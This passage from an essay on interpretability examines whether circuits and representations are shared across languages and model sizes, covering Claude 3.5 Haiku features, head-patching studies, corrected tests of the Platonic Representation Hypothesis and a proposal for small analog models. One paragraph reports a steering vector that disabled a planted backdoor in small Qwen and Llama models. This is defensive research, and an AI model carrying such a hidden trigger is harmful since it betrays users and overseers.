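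### Shared features in Claude 3.5 Haiku

By contrast, when Anthropic's researchers compared features, they found more sharing in the larger model. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small production model, shared more than twice the proportion of its features between languages that a smaller model did. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku. According to Anthropic's summary of the findings, asking for the opposite of "small" in different languages activated the same core features for smallness and for opposites. These triggered a feature for largeness, which the model then expressed in the language of the question.

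Anthropic takes this as evidence that shared circuitry increases with scale. But the statistic counts features, and a model can activate the same features in two languages without connecting them in the same way. The example about opposites is closer to evidence of a shared circuit because it traces the model's steps from question to answer.

Comparing two models can't show whether the increase in shared features continues, slows or stops at larger sizes. The proportion of shared features also depends on the feature dictionaries. A larger dictionary may split one general feature into several that each respond to a single language, and a dictionary that reconstructs the model's activations badly may miss general features. Comparisons between model sizes therefore need dictionaries of similar quality.

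The results from XLM-R and Claude don't directly contradict each other. A large model could represent more concepts in a form common to all languages, as the Claude result suggests, but spread each concept over more dimensions. That would reduce the overlap between lists of 50 dimensions. The models also differ in type, age and training objective, so we can't attribute the different results to size.

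### Verb endings in 29 languages

In *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026) come closest to measuring how reuse across languages changes with model size. They gave models an infinitive and a pronoun and asked for the present-tense verb. In Spanish, for example, "comer" becomes "como" with "yo" and "comes" with "tú". They kept only verbs whose two forms differ in their last token, and only prompts the model answered correctly.

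The comparison works as follows:

1. Swap the pronoun to make a corrupted prompt, patch in one attention head at a time, and measure how much of the preference for the right ending it restores.
2. Arrange the results for all heads in a table, one for each language.
3. Ignore the signs, and correlate the tables of two languages within the same model.

A high correlation means the same heads matter in both languages. The average correlation was 0.59 across six models of 3 to 9 billion parameters and 24 languages whose verbs change for person or number. It ranged from 0.50 to 0.69 depending on which pronouns the researchers swapped. Individual pairs varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.32.

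Gidi and colleagues also tested Chinese, Danish, Norwegian and Swedish, which don't change the verb in these cases. Because there is no second form to compare with, they measured only the logit of the right form. The heads that mattered in these four languages were much less similar to those in the other 24. English changes the verb only for the third person singular ("speak", "speaks"). In all six models, its heads were more similar to those of the 24 languages when the verb took the "-s" ending than when it didn't.

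This suggests that models reuse heads for a grammatical operation, not for a group of languages, but noise could also explain the result. When the verb doesn't change, the clean and corrupted prompts have the same answer, so patching has little to restore. The resulting table may contain mostly small, noisy values, and noise lowers any correlation. Comparing two separate sets of verbs within one language would show how much of the difference comes from noise.

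The study's similarity scores are weaker evidence that heads function alike across languages than they appear to be. For heads that ranked in the top 20 in both languages, Gidi and colleagues compared how much attention went to the pronoun, to the infinitive and to everything else, and found an average similarity of about 0.93. But with only three categories, one of which receives most of the attention, almost any two heads will look alike. For example, important heads put an average of 29% of their attention on the pronoun in languages that change the verb and 18% in those that don't. Gidi and colleagues treat these profiles as clearly different, yet their cosine similarity is 0.98.

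To examine size, Gidi and colleagues ran 12 models on a smaller set of 16 languages. Three families had more than one size:

| Family | Sizes tested (parameters) |
|---|---|
| BLOOM | 560 million, 1.1 billion, 1.7 billion, 3 billion, 7.1 billion |
| Gemma 2 | 2 billion, 9 billion |
| Qwen2 | 0.5 billion, 1.5 billion, 7 billion |

The similarity between heads for different languages rose with model size in some families and flattened or hardly changed in others, so no single relationship with parameter count fits them all. Accuracy on the task didn't explain the pattern either, since models that did equally well in two languages could still differ in how similar their heads for those languages were.

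The flattening is hard to interpret. Two sizes can't show a curve levelling off and three barely can, so only the BLOOM family has enough sizes to look for this. The set of prompts also changes with model size, because larger models answer more prompts correctly, which adds harder verbs and perhaps more languages. Similarity might stay level because these harder cases offset a real increase on the easy ones. Using only the verbs that every model in a family gets right would remove this problem.

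Gidi and colleagues also tested BLOOM-1.7B at eight points in training, from 1,000 to 300,000 steps. Similarity between languages tended to rise throughout, though some pairs rose sharply at first and then levelled off. Reuse fell in OLMo-2-1B, but that study compared prompts for a single task rather than languages. The rise in BLOOM may also be partly because patching has clearer effects once a model has learned the task.

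### The mix of training languages

Sharing between languages may depend on how much text in each language a model was trained on. Stańczak and colleagues found that a language's average overlap with other languages correlated strongly with the amount of training text in that language. Since most models are trained on far more English than any other language, the shared components might be English ones that the model learned to use for other languages.

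*Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) tested this by training models on different ratios of English to other languages. A cross-layer transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder but learns to reproduce what the MLP blocks add to the residual stream, so researchers can use it to trace how features in one layer affect those in later layers. The study found that models form shared representations even when no language dominates the training text. Separate features in the last layers then select the output language, and changing a small set of them switched it. Zhang and colleagues found a similar arrangement for verbs in Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct, where English-specific components in the late layers add to a mostly shared circuit.

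The paper concludes that the shared representations are a property of the architecture, but its experiment supports only the narrower claim that they don't require a dominant language. The experiment varied the training data and not the architecture, so the sharing could come from structure the languages have in common, and a different architecture trained on the same text might also develop shared representations.

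The mix of languages in the training data may also explain why similarity rises with size in one family and flattens in another. BLOOM's developers deliberately trained it on dozens of languages, while other families use different mixes. A small model trained on little text in a language may have to reuse components learned from better-represented languages, while a larger model might learn enough from the same text to develop separate ones. Training models of several sizes on each of several language mixes would show whether the mix changes the size at which reuse stops rising.

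## Whether sharing levels off as models grow

In some model families, the heads used for different languages grow more alike with model size, while in others the similarity flattens. A flat stretch is weak evidence that sharing has reached a limit. Convincing evidence would require overlap values, corrected for chance, from models of several sizes with several seeds at each size. A curve that levels off would also have to fit those values clearly better than a steady rise does.

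### An example with invented values

Suppose someone trains two models from different seeds at each of five sizes and measures how much their circuits overlap, correcting for chance. The overlap values in this table are invented. The other columns give the best-fitting straight line and a curve that levels off.

| Parameters | Invented overlap | Steady rise | Levelling curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
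| 320 million | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| 1 billion | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| 3.2 billion | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| 10 billion | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.56 |

Each step multiplies the model size by about 3.2. The straight line rises by 0.064 per step. The levelling curve is $0.60 - 0.30 \times 0.6^k$, where $k$ is the number of steps from the smallest model, so it approaches 0.60 from below. By eye, the values clearly level off.

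Now suppose that the overlap varies between pairs of seeds with a standard deviation of 0.05. The usual measure of misfit divides each error by this noise, squares it and adds up the results:

$$\chi^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{5}\left(\frac{y_i - \hat{y}_i}{0.05}\right)^2$$

Here $y_i$ is a measured value and $\hat{y}_i$ is the fitted one. The misfit is about 1.4 for the line and 0.01 for the curve. But the curve has three adjustable numbers and the line has two, so the curve would fit a little better even if the true trend were a straight line. The misfit would have to fall by at least 3.84 to justify the extra number at the 5% level, and it falls by only 1.4. The line is within 0.034 of every measured value, which is less than the noise, so these data aren't enough to distinguish the two trends.

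The line and the curve give very different predictions for larger models. At 1 trillion parameters, the line predicts an overlap of 0.85, compared with 0.60 for the curve.

Adding seeds would only slowly improve the chance of detecting levelling. If the levelling curve is correct, researchers would need about six independent pairs of models at each size, or twelve models, to detect the levelling 80% of the time. So far, the seed comparisons of heads and neurons stop at 410 million parameters.

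### False plateaus and false rises

Even a clear plateau can come from the way researchers measure overlap. An overlap index can't exceed 1, so it has to flatten as it gets close. If the mismatch between two circuits halved with every tenfold increase in size, the overlap might go from 0.60 to 0.80, 0.90 and 0.95. The gains would shrink even though the circuits were converging at a constant rate. Plotting the mismatch on a logarithmic scale would show that constant rate.

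In practice the ceiling is well below 1, because even circuits from the same model don't match perfectly. Rai and colleagues compared circuits for variants of one task within one model and found that edge overlap averaged 0.30 to 0.66, depending on the task, the model and what they varied. If this ceiling falls as models grow, as it did for the copying circuits in Pythia, separately trained models could become more alike while their measured overlap stayed flat. Researchers therefore need to report how much repeated extractions from the same model overlap at each model size.

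A plateau can also appear because small models have already mastered the task. On the copying task that Bayat Makou and colleagues used, Pythia-70M ranked the right word first on 30% to 67% of prompts, depending on how common the words were. Every larger model did so on at least 92.9%. Overlap might change between 70 and 160 million parameters because accuracy is still rising, and then hold steady because accuracy has little room left to improve. Researchers could test this with a set of tasks that models master at different sizes. If the overlap for each task flattened soon after models mastered it, the plateaus would reflect the tasks and not a general limit on sharing.

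Changes in circuit size can have the same effect. In the same study, the share of edges in the circuit fell from about 30% in the 70M model to about 3% in the 1.4B model, which lowers the Jaccard index expected by chance. Suppose pairs of models at each of the five Pythia sizes had a chance-corrected overlap of exactly 0.30. With circuits of the sizes Bayat Makou and colleagues found, the raw index would fall from 0.43 at 70M to 0.35 at 160M, then level off between 0.31 and 0.33 from 410M to 1.4B, even though the corrected overlap was the same at every size.

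Larger models also have more candidates for a match, and this alone can make a best-match score rise and then level off. This bias has affected the best-known evidence that models converge.

### No direct test for circuits

No published study appears to measure the overlap between circuits in separately trained models at several sizes, with several seeds at each size. The closest results are Trott's regression, which compares how one type of head develops during training, and the shrinking core of the Pythia copying circuits, which comes from repeated extractions within single models.

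The studies discussed so far also don't track how many distinct circuits researchers find as they add models or tasks. The closest example is the set of 50 networks that Chughtai and colleagues trained on one mathematical group, but the possible representations of that group were already known.

Such a count could be informative long before it was complete. Statisticians estimate the chance that the next animal caught belongs to an unseen species by dividing the number of species caught exactly once by the total number of animals caught. Researchers could do the same with circuits if they agreed on when two circuits count as the same. If they had traced 200 circuits and ten types had appeared only once, they would estimate about a 5% chance that the next circuit would be a new type. If the estimate stayed at 30% as they traced more circuits, that would suggest the list was far from complete.

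### Do representations converge?

The best evidence at larger scale is about representations, the activations a model computes for each input, regardless of which components produced them. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue that as vision models and language models get larger, they measure the distance between data points in increasingly similar ways. The paper proposes that models are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, which it likens to Plato's ideal forms.

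Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, repeated the comparison with corrections for chance. They used 1,024 images with matching texts and paired language models from three families with vision models from five, for a total of 204 model pairs. Like Huh and colleagues, they compared every layer of one model with every layer of the other and kept the highest similarity.

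This procedure favours large models in two ways. The chance level of CKA rises with the width of the activations, and the widest models here had eight dimensions per sample. Deeper models also offer more pairs of layers. For two unrelated models with $L_A$ and $L_B$ layers, the expected highest score can be as large as

$$\mu + C\sigma\sqrt{\log(L_A L_B)}$$

where $\mu$ is the average chance score, $\sigma$ measures its spread and $C$ is a constant. In a simulation with random activations, the highest CKA was clearly larger for models with 128 layers than for models with two.

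Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects as follows:

1. Find the highest similarity $T$ over all pairs of layers.
2. Shuffle which text goes with which image, using the same shuffle for every layer, and find the highest similarity again.
3. Repeat the shuffle many times, and take the threshold $\tau$ that only about 5% of the scores exceed.
4. Compute the calibrated score $\max\left(\frac{T-\tau}{1-\tau},\, 0\right)$.

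Calibration lowered the correlation between linear CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45. For Procrustes distance, which measures how well one set of activations can be rotated onto another, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39. Much of the apparent convergence therefore came from width and depth, though a moderate trend remained.

The result was different for a measure based on neighbours. For each item, it lists the $k$ items with the most similar activations in one model, and does the same in the other model. If $c_i$ is the number of items that appear on both lists for item $i$, the score over $n$ items is

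$$\frac{c_1 + c_2 + \dots + c_n}{nk}$$

With ten neighbours and 1,024 items, the chance level is about 0.01 for models of any width. This measure's correlation with ability stayed near 0.85 after calibration. More capable language models matched vision models more closely in which items they placed near each other, but they did not match them in the distances between items.

A correlation can't distinguish a steady rise from one that slows down, so these results don't show whether neighbour agreement saturates. They also rank models by ability, which tracks size only loosely. When Gröger and colleagues compared language models with video models, the smaller video models appeared to limit agreement however large the language model was. Anyone who kept one model fixed and small while the other grew could mistake that limit for saturation.

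*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the earlier comparison changed two things at once. The neighbour measure looks at small groups of items and ignores exact distances, while CKA looks at all the items and depends on exact distances. The paper's own measure covers all the items but ignores exact distances. It links each model's items into a minimum spanning tree, the network that connects them all with the shortest total length, and counts the links that two models' trees share. After calibration, agreement on this measure also generally rose with model capacity.

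They take this as evidence that convergence extends beyond local neighbourhoods, but some of the agreement on the tree must be the same local agreement measured again. The tree always includes each item's link to its nearest neighbour, so at least half of its links join an item to its nearest neighbour.

You and colleagues also tested distances, by giving each shared link the weight

$$w = \exp\left(-\frac{|\log D_X - \log D_Y|}{\tau}\right)$$

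where $D_X$ and $D_Y$ are the link's rescaled lengths in the two models, and $\tau$ (unrelated to the threshold above) sets how closely they must agree. The rise with capacity flattened as they made $\tau$ smaller. At their middle setting of 0.01, a difference of just 1% in length cuts a link's weight to 0.37. At the strictest, 0.0001, the same difference cuts it to practically nothing. A score with so little room above zero would look flat at any model size, so the strictest setting says little about whether distances slowly converge.

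### 162 vision models and an untrained control

In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) ran 162 vision models on 22,248 photographs of objects and summarised each model's similarities between images as 50 dimensions. A dimension gives every image a score, which might be high for animals and close to zero for everything else. The researchers matched dimensions one to one between models and corrected for chance by shuffling the images, a control that most comparisons of representations lack. They then averaged each model's matches with all the others.

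| Source of the dimensions | Average match with the trained models |
|---|---|
| Trained models | 0.196 |
| Untrained networks | 0.047 |
| Raw pixels | 0.031 |
| Random noise | 0.030 |

Two analyses of the same model had a median match of 0.84, far higher than the average match between different trained models, so the trained models shared only a modest part of their structure. Training is clearly responsible for most of what they did share. But when Mahner and colleagues compared untrained networks with each other, the average match was 0.223, slightly higher than among the trained models. Networks can evidently resemble each other before they have learned anything, because they process the same images.

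The match had almost no correlation with the number of parameters (0.08, p = 0.31) or with accuracy. Every model had 50 dimensions and the matching was one to one, so larger models couldn't score higher by having more candidates. Because the match didn't rise with size, this result doesn't show a plateau. Each model's score also averages its matches with models of all sizes, so it can't show whether large models agree more with each other than small models do.

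People rated 78% of the least shared dimensions as uninterpretable, compared with 4% of the most shared. Yet the least shared dimensions contributed about as much as the most shared ones to a model's similarities between images. If the same is true of circuits, researchers will mostly explain and publish the ones that recur, and they will overestimate how much models share if they judge universality from those.

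### Similar representations from different circuits

Different components can produce the same representation. Suppose one model has a single head that adds 2 units of "Mary" to the residual stream, while another has one head that adds 3 units and a second that removes 1. The residual streams are identical after these heads run, so CKA and the neighbour measure would both give a perfect score. But comparing the circuits would show that the second model has a suppressing head, whose removal raises the logit of "Mary", and that the first model has no such head.

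The untrained vision networks are an example of this in real data. They share representational structure even though none of them has learned a circuit for recognising anything.

The image–text studies give even less direct evidence about circuits because of how they summarise a text. Gröger and colleagues averaged the activations over all its tokens, which removes most of the evidence of where information was in the text. The circuits for induction and indirect object identification work by moving information from one position to another. Two language models could therefore represent the same texts as similar while using quite different attention heads to complete a sentence.

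### From 8 billion parameters to frontier models

Shao and colleagues note that most direct work on circuits covers models with around 8 billion parameters or fewer. They cite an exception, Lieberum and colleagues (2023), who recovered mechanisms in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model. This is evidence that circuit analysis is possible at that size. But researchers can't tell from one large model whether circuits become more alike as models grow, because they need comparable circuits from other models. Anthropic has also traced circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku but hasn't published the model's size.

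The developers of the leading closed models generally don't publish parameter counts, so outsiders can only estimate how much larger the models people use in 2026 are than those in circuit studies. In *Position*, Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025) propose that laboratories release small open "analog" versions of their largest models, at 0.5% to 5% of the original size. They work out the cost of an analog with 8 billion parameters. As a rough guide, the original would then have between 160 billion and 1.6 trillion parameters. That is 20 to 200 times as many as the 8-billion-parameter models near the upper end of most circuit research, and about 2 to 23 times as many as Chinchilla.

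Under the proposal, a laboratory would have to publish the analog within one to three months of deploying the large model. It would train the analog on the same data with the same objectives, and then distil the large model into it by training the analog to imitate the large model's outputs. Outside researchers could study the analog and apply what they learned to the original. The plan depends on findings about the small model also holding for the large one.

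Upadhyay and colleagues support this mainly with evidence from steering vectors, which are directions added to a model's activations to change its behaviour. They report that Oozeer and colleagues found a vector that disabled a planted back door in a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters. A learned translation of that vector then cut the back door's success rate from about 100% to under 5% in a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. Oozeer is also an author of the proposal. Lee and colleagues moved seven steering directions from Llama 3 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters to one with 8 billion, where they had nearly the same effects as directions found in that model.

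These results are encouraging, but the models compared differ in size by a factor of at most eight. Lee and colleagues also found similar token embeddings in models of up to 70 billion parameters, but embeddings are only the input to the first layer. Upadhyay and colleagues say they expect a steering vector from a 1-billion-parameter model to work in one of 70 or 700 billion, but they cite no test of this.

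A steering vector can also transfer between models with different circuits, because transfer only requires that adding a certain direction has a similar effect in both models, whichever components normally produce that direction. Shao and colleagues tested circuit transfer more directly, and their method worked well only from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to a 3-billion-parameter one.

Upadhyay and colleagues partly attribute the transfer to the convergence that Huh and colleagues described. The later corrections weaken that explanation but don't refute the proposal. An analog would share its training data, architecture family and outputs with the original, so it should resemble the original much more closely than a vision model resembles a language model.

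The proposed budget might be too small to produce that resemblance, though. It allows 5,700 GPU-hours (about $70,000) to train an 8-billion-parameter analog before distillation. If each GPU sustained 400 trillion operations per second, this would be enough for roughly 170 billion tokens. Developers have trained open models of this size on trillions of tokens, so the analog would train on only a small part of the data that the proposal requires it to share.

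A small model can't be used to study an ability it lacks. Pythia-70M never learned indirect object identification, so nobody could have found the circuit for that task by examining that model. Upadhyay and colleagues intend analogs to lack some of the original's abilities, which limits misuse, but the abilities that only the largest models have are among those that most need explaining.

A laboratory with both models could test the assumption. Outside researchers would trace a circuit in the analog and predict what ablating the corresponding steps would do in the original. The laboratory would then run the ablations and publish the success rates of these predictions and of predictions made without the analog. Repeating this with analogs of several sizes would show how quickly the predictions get worse as the difference in size grows.
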